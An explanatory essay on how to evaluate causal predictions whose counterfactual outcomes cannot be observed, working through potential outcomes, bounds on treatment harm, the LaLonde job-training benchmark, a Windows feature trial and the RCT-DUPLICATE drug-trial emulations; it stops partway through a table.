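# How to evaluate an AI's predictions about outcomes that can never be observed

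## What cannot be observed, and what can be checked instead

A causal prediction is a claim about what an action will cause, such as a drug curing an infection, a training course leading to a job, or a change to a program keeping its users. People usually judge a prediction by waiting for the outcome and comparing the two. This only partly works for causal predictions, because each one compares at least two courses of events and only one of them happens. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and it is the same problem when an AI system predicts what a treatment, a policy or one of its own actions would do.

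Suppose a patient, Maria, has an infection, takes a drug on Monday and is well by Friday. Let Y(1) be her state on Friday if she takes the drug and Y(0) her state on Friday if she doesn't, with 1 for recovery and 0 for continued illness. These are called her potential outcomes, and both are defined whether or not she takes the drug. The effect of the drug on Maria is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Her Y(1) is 1, since she took the drug and recovered. If her Y(0) is 0, the effect is 1 and the drug cured her. If her Y(0) is also 1, the effect is 0 and she would have recovered anyway. Nobody can ever observe her Y(0), because she took the drug.

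*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. We can't observe both potential outcomes for the same unit (a person, a machine, a plot of land), so we can't observe the effect. Holland stressed "observe" because we may still be able to know the effect. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of both outcomes, but only by assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would lose that confidence if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. The switch can at least be flicked back, but a ten-year-old who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course can't go back and spend that year without it.

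Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that a unit behaves today as it did yesterday, as a laboratory scientist does with a well-understood instrument. The second is to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average, instead of the effect on a single unit. This equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so the two averages can come from different people, some who take the drug and others who don't. Both approaches rest on assumptions that usually cannot be tested with the data.

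### Three kinds of prediction

"Maria would still be ill if she had not taken the drug" is a counterfactual prediction, a claim about what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. "The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 points" is an interventional prediction, a claim about what happens, usually on average, when somebody imposes an action on a population. "If Maria takes the drug, she has a 60% chance of being well by Friday," said before she decides, is a conditional forecast. It can be scored on Friday if she takes the drug, but if she declines, it permanently becomes a counterfactual prediction.

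The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Association concerns which things tend to occur together. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which a shop can learn from its receipts. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted, such as how many patients would recover if doctors gave all of them the drug. Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(A = 1)), where "do" means that somebody sets the action A rather than just observing who chooses it. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened under a different action in a case whose outcome is already known, such as Maria's.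 Data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions at the next.

Conditional forecasts fit this scheme awkwardly because they can be read in two ways. "If you take the drug" can mean "if I learn that you took it" (association) or "if I have you take it" (intervention), and the two readings can lead to opposite advice.

### Averages without an experiment

Suppose researchers run a flawless trial. They assign the drug by coin flip, everybody complies, the sample is enormous, and 60% recover with the drug against 40% without. The average effect is 20 points. Now suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same infection, half of them mild cases and half severe, and its doctors prefer to save the drug for the severe ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

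| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Went without | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 1,000 | 520 (52%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among both mild and severe cases, yet the patients who took it recovered less often overall than those who didn't. Severity is a confounder, which distorts the overall comparison because it influences both who gets the drug and who recovers. A forecaster should give a 48% chance of recovery to a patient known only to have taken the drug, but should predict a 60% recovery rate if every patient took it.

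The figures are easy to correct here. Comparing mild cases with mild and severe with severe, then averaging over the two groups, recovers the trial's 60% and 40%. This correction depends on unconfoundedness, the assumption that treatment was as good as randomly assigned among patients with the same measured features. If the doctors also withheld the drug from patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the corrected figure would still be wrong and no one could tell from the table. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) notes that the assumption is untestable but holds naturally in a randomized trial.

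The repair also requires overlap, meaning that patients of every kind had some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the hospital would have no untreated severe patients to compare them with, however many records it kept.

The propensity score makes both conditions easier to handle. It is the probability that a patient with given features receives the treatment, which here is 0.2 for a mild case and 0.8 for a severe one. Overlap means that the score is never exactly 0 or 1. Analysts can also weight each treated patient by 1 divided by the score, so a mild patient who took the drug counts as five patients and a severe one counts as 1.25. The 160 recoveries among treated mild patients then count as 800, and the 320 among treated severe patients count as 400, which makes 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%.

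### What a perfect trial leaves open

So randomization, or a good enough substitute, settles the averages. How many patients did the drug harm? With a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome there are only four types of patient: those who recover either way, those who recover only with the drug (helped), those who recover only without it (harmed), and those who stay ill either way. The trial pins down two sums:

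- helped + recover either way = 60%
- harmed + recover either way = 40%

Subtract, and helped − harmed = 20%. The harmed share cannot fall below zero, and at zero the drug helps 20% of patients. Nor can it exceed 40%, because everybody whom the drug harms would have recovered without it, and only 40% do. Each value in between fits the trial equally well. The two extremes look like this:

| Type | Without the drug | With the drug | Least harm | Most harm |
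|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | well | well | 40% | 0% |
| Helped | ill | well | 20% | 60% |
| Harmed | well | ill | 0% | 40% |
| Ill either way | ill | ill | 40% | 0% |

In one population the drug harms no one and often does nothing, while in the other it determines whether each patient recovers, helping some and harming the rest. Even a trial with a million participants would find the same recovery rates in both, 60% with the drug and 40% without. In general, if a share p₁ recovers with treatment and p₀ without, the harmed share lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁). *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that no method can narrow this range from those two rates alone. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) explains that, in general, randomization identifies the distributions of the outcome with treatment, Y(1), and without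 it, Y(0), only separately, whereas harm depends on how the two pair up within a person.

The same arithmetic applies to Maria if she was in the trial. She is among the 60% who took the drug and recovered, and the people it helped make up between 20 and 60 of those 60 percentage points. The probability that she recovered because of the drug is therefore between one third and one. Tian and Pearl (2000) derived these limits in *Probabilities of Causation* for what they call the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause.

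Measured features can narrow the range. Suppose a blood marker splits the patients into halves. In one half, 90% recover with the drug and 30% without it; in the other, 30% and 50% do. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but the formula now gives a harmed share of 0 to 10% in the first half and 20 to 50% in the second. That makes 10 to 30% overall, so the drug must harm some patients. Kallus found the same pattern in data from a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling. Judging by re-employment rates alone, a switch from private to public counselling might have hurt nobody, and its average effect was slightly positive. Once Kallus added the participants' background characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people must have missed out on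 a job they would otherwise have found, though they can't be identified from the data.

### The case against untestable claims

One response to the table of extremes is to reject the question. The statistician Dawid (2000) argued in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* that because nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome, nobody can check a modeller's assumptions about it, even when the conclusions depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactuals "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting the effects of actions. He also asked that models which no observation can tell apart lead to the same inferences. The two populations above fail this requirement because their trial results are identical but the answer is 0% for one and 40% for the other.

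Dawid still accepts the question of whether aspirin will help a headache. Questions like this belong to the study of the effects of causes, which he describes in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) as "hypothetical forecasting". He sees a problem with asking whether it was the aspirin that made the headache go away.

The underlying disagreement is about chance. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl holds that adding enough unobserved variables can make any probabilistic causal model deterministic, and Dawid denies it. On Pearl's view, Maria's immune system, her sleep and many other things fix a definite value for her Y(0), and each patient belongs to one of the four types. If recovery involves genuine chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened to her, only a probability.

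Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied to Dawid that physical laws are full of counterfactuals. Ohm's law gives the voltage across a resistor for currents that nobody ran through it, and physicists can still test the law. Pearl treats "the aspirin did it" as shorthand for a prediction that aspirin will help the same person next time, which an experiment can test by following people through many headaches. This is persuasive for headaches, but it requires repeated episodes and a person who stays much the same between them. Such an experiment is impossible for a patient who died or a policy that a country can adopt only once.

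Pearl's other point, that data can refute some assumptions about counterfactuals, seems to me stronger in principle, and the blood marker illustrates it. Assuming that the drug never harms anyone would narrow the range of 0 to 40% to exactly 0, but the assumption is false, because recovery drops from 50% to 30% with the drug in the second half of the patients. Hospital records alone cannot test unconfoundedness, but it can be refuted in the same way once there is a trial to compare them with.

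Bounds are a different answer to Dawid, because they limit the conclusion to what the data support, which is sometimes a great deal. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug is rarely to blame. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. If none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died at the trial's rate. The non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so the users who died would have lived without the drug, which means it killed Mr. A. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers to get such a clear result, but the two datasets together settle a question about one man that neither could settle alone.

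A middle position keeps potential outcomes but drops some of the assumptions modellers add to them. Pearl's structural causal models are sets of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes, and their users typically assume that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects to this assumption, which no data can test and which yields exact answers to questions that no randomized experiment on the observed variables could answer.

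Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Realizability* that experiments can reveal more about counterfactuals than Dawid or Holland supposed. In their example, an auditor suspects that speeding-ticket software penalizes red cars. Colour might also affect how fast people drive, so the auditor wants to know how often the software would issue a ticket if a blue car were red but still moved at the speed it had as a blue car. This combines the colour from one world with the speed from another, but the auditor can still sample it by recolouring the car in the video, which gives the software red pixels and leaves the speed unchanged. This works because colour reaches the software only through the pixels.

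The limit comes from a single physical constraint. A unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once, so Maria's body can respond to Monday's dose or to its absence, but not both. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive Holland's problem as a theorem from this constraint, which means no experiment can observe Y(1) and Y(0) together for the same unit. Their sequel, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), proves that if experimenters cannot sample a quantity even in principle, they cannot calculate it exactly without stronger assumptions. The new kinds of experiment still narrow the bounds.

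### Substitutes for the missing answer

Nobody can observe Maria's Y(0), so researchers check something related instead. Where a randomized experiment exists, they can estimate the same effect from non-randomized data and compare the estimate with the experiment's result, called a randomized benchmark. They can also use insurance records to imitate a drug trial, sometimes before the trial has reported its results. With semi-synthetic data, they keep real people's records but generate the outcomes from a known formula, so they know both potential outcomes. Biologists can switch off genes in the laboratory, hold back some of the results, and test a model's predictions against them.

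A falsification test can show that a causal claim is wrong but never that it is right. Bounds, such as those on harm, can serve as this kind of test, for instance of a simulated patient. Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions that people made under one rule to estimate how well a new rule would do. Language models can forecast the results of economics trials, and researchers can compare the forecasts with what the trials found. When a decision-maker will try only one of several options, a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities for the option tried, though forecasters may gain by misreporting on the rest. When the outcome will come too late or not at all, judges can score forecasters against one another. A software agent can state what its next action will do before it acts, so that the prediction can be compared with the result.

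## Job training and a Windows feature: estimates compared with randomized trials

The best-known comparison between estimates from non-randomized data and the results of a randomized trial uses a job training program from the 1970s. Economists have argued for four decades about what the comparison shows.

### LaLonde's test

The National Supported Work Demonstration guaranteed 9 to 18 months of work to Americans who had great difficulty finding jobs: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. Participants worked in small crews with a counsellor. The organisation in charge picked participants at random from the qualified applicants and followed the rest as a control group.

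LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used this trial to test the methods economists used when they had no trial. He first calculated the program's effect from the trial data. The 297 men in the program and the 425 in the control group had similar average earnings in 1975, before it began ($3,066 and $3,027, in 1982 dollars like all his figures). In 1978, after it ended, the participants earned $5,976 and the controls $5,090, so the program raised men's earnings by $886 a year. For women, with 600 participants and 585 controls, the effect was $851 in 1979. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically strays by chance, of about $470 for men and $310 for women.

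LaLonde then set aside the control group. Without it, an economist knows what the participants earned but must use other people to estimate what they would have earned without the program. Economists usually drew these people from national surveys. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) supplied 2,493 men and 595 women. The Current Population Survey (CPS), linked to Social Security records, supplied 15,992 men and 11,132 women. LaLonde also selected smaller groups from both surveys, such as men who were out of work when interviewed, to more closely match the people the program admitted.

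The survey members were poor stand-ins. The PSID men had earned $19,056 in 1975, about six times as much as the participants. Economists expected statistical adjustment to make up for such gaps, so LaLonde tried the standard adjustments in turn. These are some of his estimates of the program's effect on men:

| Method | Compared with PSID men | Compared with CPS men | Compared with the trial's controls |
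|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in 1978 earnings | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | $886 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | $798 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975 to 1978 | $425 | $1,714 | $847 |
| The same, adjusted for age | −$749 | $195 | $856 |
| Adjusted for everything recorded, including 1975 earnings | −$1,228 | −$805 | $662 |

Every method gives roughly the right answer with the trial's own controls, so the errors come from the choice of comparison group rather than the formulas. Comparing earnings growth instead of earnings levels removes any fixed gap between the groups, but it assumes that without the training, participants' earnings would have grown by the same amount as the comparison group's. That assumption may not hold, because the participants were younger than the survey members and many had joined after a bad spell from which they might have recovered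 anyway.

Across all the survey groups, the estimates that adjusted for everything recorded ranged from −$1,228 to $1,466 for men and from −$99 to $2,919 for women. A method that also modelled who joins a program gave estimates from −$1,333 to $213 for men. An economist without the trial would have had little basis to choose among these estimates, and many of them would have led a government to cancel a program that worked.

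### A near-match, and how far it held

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, reported a much better result from LaLonde's data. They recovered his records from old storage tapes and kept only the men whose 1974 earnings they knew, which left 185 of the 297 participants and 260 of the 425 controls. Among these men, the effect measured in the trial was $1,794, more than twice LaLonde's figure, perhaps because a larger share of them had been out of work for a long time.

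Dehejia and Wahba used the propensity score, here the probability that a man with given features is a program participant and not a survey member. They compared participants with survey members who had similar scores and discarded survey members unlike any participant. Their estimates came close to $1,794. They concluded that LaLonde's methods had failed because they drew on thousands of men who did not resemble the participants.

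Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, re-examined the result and found that the estimates changed a great deal depending on which features went into the propensity score and which men were analysed. They considered matching a useful tool but not "a general solution to the evaluation problem".

Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reran the comparison with nine adjustment methods, from plain regression to recent machine learning. They also made trimmed versions of the data, dropping participants with no good counterpart in the survey and keeping one matched survey member for each remaining participant. Trimming changes the group under study, so they recalculated the trial's estimate for the remaining participants. The next part explains the test in the last column of this table.

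| Participants and comparison group | Trial's answer | Nine adjusted estimates | "Effect" on 1975 earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's men, CPS | $1,794 | $1,023 to $1,729 | −$1,097 to −$1,587 |
| The same, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,398 to $2,138 | −$1,231 to −$1,689 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's men, PSID | $1,794 | $4 to $2,438 | −$1,914 to −$4,347 |
| The same, trimmed | $306 | −$1,429 to −$2,038 | −$3,456 to −$4,229 |

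The CPS rows support Dehejia and Wahba. All nine methods give positive estimates, which cluster around the trial's estimate after trimming. With the PSID, trimming also brings the estimates closer together, but they cluster around a loss of nearly $2,000, while the trial showed a small gain. Only 80 participants remain in that version, so chance could explain the gap.

On LaLonde's original 297 men, the modern methods do badly. Using the CPS for comparison, Imbens and Xu got estimates between −$271 and −$946, while the trial's estimate was $886. Dehejia and Wahba's near-match with the trial depended more on which men were in their sample than on adjusting for 1974 earnings, which LaLonde could not do, much as Smith and Todd had suspected. When Imbens and Xu ignored those earnings but kept Dehejia and Wahba's 185 men, the CPS estimates stayed positive, between $703 and $1,429.

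An accurate average can also hide bad estimates for particular kinds of people. With the untrimmed CPS data, one method came within about $250 of the trial's average effect. Imbens and Xu then used it to estimate the effect separately for participants with different backgrounds. In the trial, those effects ran from −$236 to $3,817. In the survey comparison, they ran from −$5,667 to $7,102, and over a quarter of participants appeared to lose money from the program. Overestimates and underestimates had largely cancelled out in the average. Anyone using these estimates to decide whom to admit would have turned away many men the program was likely to help.

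### Testing on earnings from before the program

Imbens and Xu distrust even the successful CPS estimates because of a placebo test, which estimates the program's "effect" on something it cannot have changed. None of these men had joined by 1975, so the true effect on their 1975 earnings is zero. Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings as the outcome, removed 1975 earnings and employment from the features to adjust for, and ran the nine methods again. If adjustment makes the participants and the survey members comparable, the estimates should be close to zero. Medical researchers use a similar test, the negative control, on outcomes that a drug cannot influence.

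With the trial's own controls, the estimate was $265, which could easily be due to chance. With the CPS, every method gave an estimate that the program had cut earnings by more than $1,000 in a year before it started. Trimming didn't help, and the PSID results were worse.

Nine methods can agree with each other, and roughly with the trial, and still fail, because they all estimate the same quantity, which is the gap in earnings between participants and survey members with the same ten recorded features. These features cover age, schooling, race, marriage, and earnings and employment in 1974 and 1975. None of them records drug addiction or a criminal conviction, although the program sought out men with those histories. If such a history lowers earnings, all nine methods make the same error, because they compare groups that differ in this unrecorded way. Their agreement shows that the calculation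 is stable once the features are fixed, but it is not evidence for unconfoundedness, because all nine methods assume it.

A failed placebo test doesn't prove the main estimate wrong either. The main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, but Imbens and Xu had to leave them out to run the test. The test can't show whether it failed only because 1975 earnings are an important confounder, or because the groups differ in some unrecorded way that no adjustment here would remove.

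LaLonde had run this test himself. In his results for women, one PSID group passed the test but gave a wrong estimate, and another failed it but gave a nearly correct one. The first group consisted of 118 women who were on welfare in 1975 and out of work in 1976. After adjustment, their 1975 earnings were within about $100 of the participants', but the estimated effect was $2,915, about $2,100 above the trial's estimate. The second, a broader group of 173 welfare recipients, gave an estimate of $870, only $19 from the trial's, but their adjusted 1975 earnings differed from the participants' by about $1,500.

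Later earnings show why the first group was misleading. The trial's control women, who never entered the program, earned $2,942 more in 1979 than in 1975, while the 118 survey women earned only $665 more. Both groups had started with equally low earnings, but the control women's earnings were about to rise much more, which a single year of past earnings cannot show. In 1989, the economists James Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed using tests like this to weed out bad estimates. Imbens and Xu explain that the idea had limited success because many estimates passed and the tests gave no way to choose among them.

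When Imbens and Xu reanalysed the women's data with a reconstructed PSID group, the nine methods gave effects between $775 and $1,229, close to the trial's $821. But the methods failed when the placebo outcome was the number of children each woman had in 1975, which the program could not have affected. Every method gave a negative effect on that number, in one case a reduction of 0.74 of a child.

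Placebo tests are more convincing with a longer history. Imbens and Xu also studied lottery players in Massachusetts in the 1980s, with six years of earnings data from before the win. In the three years before winning, 194 people who won mid-sized prizes had earned about $4,600 a year less than a comparison group. After Imbens and Xu used one of the methods to adjust for earnings before those three years and for features such as age and the number of tickets bought, the gap was $180, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using the same method, they estimated that winning reduced later earnings by about $2,500 a year. There is no trial to confirm that figure, but a lottery assigns prizes largely at random, as a trial would, so it is easier to believe that the recorded features account for the remaining differences between the groups.

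### One feature, released in two ways

The job program is hard to use as a test because the samples are small and few survey members resemble the participants. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) offers a much closer comparison. Microsoft had added a feature to Windows that users could turn on in their settings, though few had. In the first two weeks of December 2022, Microsoft ran a trial on 435,170 devices whose owners had not turned it on. It switched the feature on for a random 2.6% of them and made it unavailable on the rest. Young and Dillon paired this trial with 445,286 similar devices from the same two weeks, whose owners were free to choose and had opted in on 4.5% of them.

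Both samples contain devices with and without the feature, and Microsoft recorded the same information about every device. The devices without the feature performed alike in the two samples, which suggests that the samples are comparable. To make the data public, Young and Dillon concealed what the feature was and what the two outcomes measured. One outcome is a yes-or-no measure that the feature was meant to change, and the other is a general performance score that the feature might change as a side effect.

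Devices whose owners opted in were used for about 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others. Heavier use is a confounder because it gives people more chances to notice a new setting and also affects how a device performs. In the raw comparison, the feature appeared to raise the general score by 1.21, while the trial's estimate was about 0.2.

To close this gap, Young and Dillon relied mainly on doubly robust estimation, which combines two approaches. One approach predicts each device's outcome with and without the feature from its recorded characteristics. The other weights devices by the propensity score, as in the hospital example in the previous section. The doubly robust estimate is the average, over all devices, of

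m₁(X) − m₀(X) + A(Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − A)(Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

Here X stands for the device's characteristics, A is 1 if it has the feature and 0 if not, and Y is its outcome. The predicted outcomes with and without the feature are m₁(X) and m₀(X), and e(X) is the propensity score. The first two terms are the predicted effect. The other two correct it using the prediction errors on real outcomes, weighted using the propensity score.

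The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct, apart from chance, if either the outcome model or the propensity scores are correct. In the hospital example, the drug's true effect was 20 points, from 40% recovery to 60%. Suppose an analyst uses a bad outcome model that ignores severity and predicts 48% recovery with the drug and 52% without. Among treated patients, its predictions are 32 points too low for mild cases and 8 points too high for severe ones. After weighting, the mild and severe groups count equally, so the average correction is (32 − 8) / 2 = 12 points, and 48% becomes 60%. The same steps turn 52% into 40%, which gives the right effect. If instead the outcome model is right but the propensity scores are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each group, so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate. The method does not protect against a confounder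 that nobody recorded, because neither model can include it.

With weighting, a device that had a 1% chance of opting in and did so counts as 100 devices, so a few such cases can outweigh all the others. Young and Dillon therefore dropped devices with a propensity score below 0.026 or above 0.974, using a standard formula that picks the cut-offs that make the estimate most precise. Almost all the dropped devices were very unlikely to opt in. Trimming removed 32% of the sample but only 8% of the devices that had the feature, and trimming alone cut the raw difference in the general score from 1.21 to 0.55. The resulting estimate applies only to the kinds of device that remain.

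The choice of cut-off can matter a lot in small samples. Young and Dillon also reanalysed the job-training data, using a rule that dropped fewer participants than Imbens and Xu's did. For the PSID comparison, three of their four methods gave gains of around $1,000, whereas all nine of the methods Imbens and Xu used had given losses.

The estimate also depends on how well the prediction models are tuned. Machine-learning models have settings, such as how finely a decision tree may divide the data, and with poor settings a model fits accidents of its training data. Tuning means choosing the settings that predict best on data the model has not seen. Young and Dillon's tuned models explained about 13% of the variation in the general score. With default settings, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, produced propensity scores so unstable that the estimated effect was −55. In general,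 the better the models predicted, the closer the final estimate came to the trial's, and the worst models gave estimates no better than the raw comparison. This is useful because a researcher can measure how well a model predicts without having a trial. Results also vary with how the software randomly splits the data, so Young and Dillon averaged 50 versions of each model.

With all these precautions, the estimated effect on the general score was 0.206, and the trial's figure for the same kinds of device was 0.210. The standard errors were 0.06 and 0.08, so a match this close is partly luck, but the adjustment clearly removed most of the error in the raw figure.

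The trial's raw difference was 0.309, and it fell to 0.210 only after Young and Dillon adjusted the trial as well. They considered the trial's two groups balanced by a common rule of thumb. But 11.5% of the devices that received the feature had low-engagement users, compared with 15.2% of the rest, and chance would almost never produce such a gap with some 11,500 devices in the smaller group. Something other than the random draw seems to have influenced which devices ended up with the feature. The benchmark therefore depends partly on the same recorded characteristics as the estimate it is supposed to check, so their agreement is a little less impressive than it looks.

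### The outcome that adjustment missed

Adjustment did not improve the estimate for the targeted measure. In the trial, the feature lowered the probability of this outcome by 43 percentage points. The best adjusted estimate from the opt-in sample was a fall of 54 points, while the raw comparison gave 53. The other adjustment methods did no better, even though they used the same devices and precautions that had worked for the general score.

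Young and Dillon suspect a hidden confounder that affects the targeted measure but not the general one. Microsoft's product team had recorded the characteristics it normally uses in its analyses, which may cover most of what affects general performance but miss what affects the targeted measure. Another possible explanation is that the two samples did not receive quite the same treatment. The feature had been available for months, so some owners who opted in may have had it for much longer than the trial's two weeks, and its effect may grow with time or with deliberate use.

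Among devices with the feature, the recorded characteristics hardly predicted the targeted outcome, which was a warning sign even without the trial. Given one device that had the outcome and one that didn't, the model would rank them correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Poor prediction doesn't prove that a confounder is missing, since an outcome can also be unpredictable because it is random. But it does mean that adjusting for these characteristics could correct very little, which is why the adjustment barely changed the raw figure. A placebo test might have revealed more, but the dataset has no measurements of either outcome from before the feature.

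The opt-in data were more reliable for ranking devices than for measuring effects. When Young and Dillon divided the devices into groups by specification, usage and manufacturer, the groups ranked in the same order in both samples. The average fall ranged from 23 points in the least affected group to 46 in the most affected in the trial, and from 41 to 56 in the opt-in sample. A company that could give the feature to only some devices would have picked the right ones using the opt-in data, but it would have overestimated the effect on all of them.

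### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers who cannot test for a hidden confounder can at least calculate how much damage one of a given strength could do. This is sensitivity analysis. Young and Dillon used a version in which the error in an estimate can be no larger than

|ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y reflects how much of the unexplained variation in the outcome the confounder would account for, and C_D reflects how much it would improve predictions of who opts in. ρ is the correlation between the confounder's influence on the outcome and its influence on opting in. A confounder causes error only if it influences both, so the formula multiplies these terms. S converts the result into the outcome's units and is larger when more of the outcome's variation is unexplained and when the propensity weights are more extreme.

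The usual summary of such an analysis is the robustness value, which is the share of the remaining variation in both the outcome and opting in that a confounder would have to explain before the true effect could be zero. Young and Dillon set ρ at 0.5 and got 1.3% for the general score and about 75% for the targeted measure. By this standard, the estimate from the targeted measure, which was 11 points off, looks far more robust than the correct estimate from the general score.

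This is because the robustness value mostly reflects the size of the effect compared with the variation that remains unexplained. The feature changed the general score by only 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between devices), and the recorded characteristics left 87% of the variation unexplained. A weak confounder could produce an effect that small, and one like total device usage, the strongest confounder measured, would be more than strong enough at a ρ of 0.5. On the targeted measure, by contrast, nearly 99% of devices without the feature had the outcome, against 45% of those whose owners opted in, and hardly any hidden trait could create a gap that wide by itself.

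The true effect on the targeted measure was not close to zero, and the estimate was too large by about a quarter. That error is about a fifth of the estimate. Because the bound is proportional to C_Y × C_D, hidden confounding could produce the error with a product only about a fifth as large as the one needed to erase the effect. The robustness value measures how strong hidden confounding would have to be to account for the whole effect. It doesn't show whether a hidden confounder exists, so it cannot be used to tell whether an estimate is wrong.

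Researchers often try to supply that information by comparing the hypothetical confounder with those they have measured, but this comparison was also misleading. According to the formula, a hidden confounder as strong as device usage would have moved the targeted estimate by about one point, but the actual error was eleven. For the general score, the comparison made the estimate look more fragile than it was. Young and Dillon had cautiously assumed a correlation of 0.5, but the measured correlation for device usage was only 0.1, which would raise the threshold from 1.3% to about 6%. Sensitivity analysis happened to give better guidance in the job-training data, where the estimates it rated most fragile were also the furthest from the trial's results.

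Young and Dillon recommend testing estimates against values other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. If the feature were worth releasing only when it lowered the targeted measure by at least 50 points, the opt-in estimate of 54 would justify releasing it, but the trial's estimate of 43 would not. A confounder that accounted for just over four points of the opt-in estimate would reverse the decision.

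## Drug trials repeated and predicted from insurance records

LaLonde's program and the Windows feature each provide only one comparison, and one match or mismatch can be luck. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, made the same kind of comparison for 32 drug trials. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tried to reproduce each trial's result from insurance claims, which record the prescriptions people fill and the diagnoses and procedures their insurers pay for. The project's reasoning, quoted in slides from Duke University (2022), is that if such studies consistently match published trials and predict ongoing ones, people can have more confidence in them where nobody has run a trial.

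### Building a trial out of insurance claims

The method is called trial emulation. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the team split each trial into its population, treatment, comparator, outcome and timing, then looked for the nearest equivalent of each in three US claims databases. The team applied each trial's entry rules to the insured patients and kept those who had just started one of the two drugs.

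Timing is easy to get wrong. Suppose an analyst counts as "treated" everyone who filled a prescription during the year. A patient who filled one in June must have survived until June, so if the months before June count as time on the drug, the drug appears to prevent deaths. Beginning follow-up for both groups on the day they start treatment removes this error. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study of when kidney patients should start dialysis. Both the study's emulation and the trial found that timing made little difference to mortality, while conventional analyses with errors of this kind reversed the association.

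For each trial, the RCT-DUPLICATE team then used propensity scores to match patients on more than 100 recorded characteristics. They checked that the matched groups were balanced and large enough. If they were, the team registered a full protocol on a public website before comparing outcomes between the drugs. This prevented them from trying several designs and reporting the one whose result came closest to the trial's.

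Most results are hazard ratios, roughly the rate of bad outcomes on one treatment divided by the rate on the other, so a ratio below 1 favours the first treatment. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.87. The ratio estimated from insurance claims was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after, so matching removed most of the error.

Some parts of a trial, such as the placebo, have no equivalent in claims, so the team used people starting another drug that should not affect the outcome as the comparison group. For three other diabetes trials, this drug came from a much cheaper, older class, and the team expected differences in wealth, which claims record poorly, to bias the results. The trials found ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, but the emulations gave 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81. All three emulations made the newer, more expensive drug look better than the trials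 did, as would happen if its users were richer and healthier.

### Three measures of agreement

The team chose three yes-or-no measures of agreement in advance. Statistical significance agreement means that both studies find a significant effect in the same direction, or that neither finds one. The team also counted partial agreement, where both show that a drug is no worse than its comparator by more than a set margin, even if the claims suggest it is better. Estimate agreement means that the emulation's estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Standardized difference agreement means that the gap between the two estimates is small compared with their combined uncertainty:

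z = (θ_trial − θ_claims) / √(SE²_trial + SE²_claims), with z between −1.96 and 1.96

Here θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and SE is its standard error.

The tests can disagree. In PLATO, a trial of drugs that prevent blood clots, the ratio was 0.84, and the emulation gave 0.92 with an interval from 0.83 to 1.02. The estimates are close enough to pass the second and third tests, but the emulation fails the first because its interval includes 1. In the kidney trial DAPA-CKD, the ratio was 0.61, and the emulation gave 0.80 with an interval from 0.52 to 1.26. That pair passes only the third test, and it passes mainly because the emulation's interval is so wide.

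| | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
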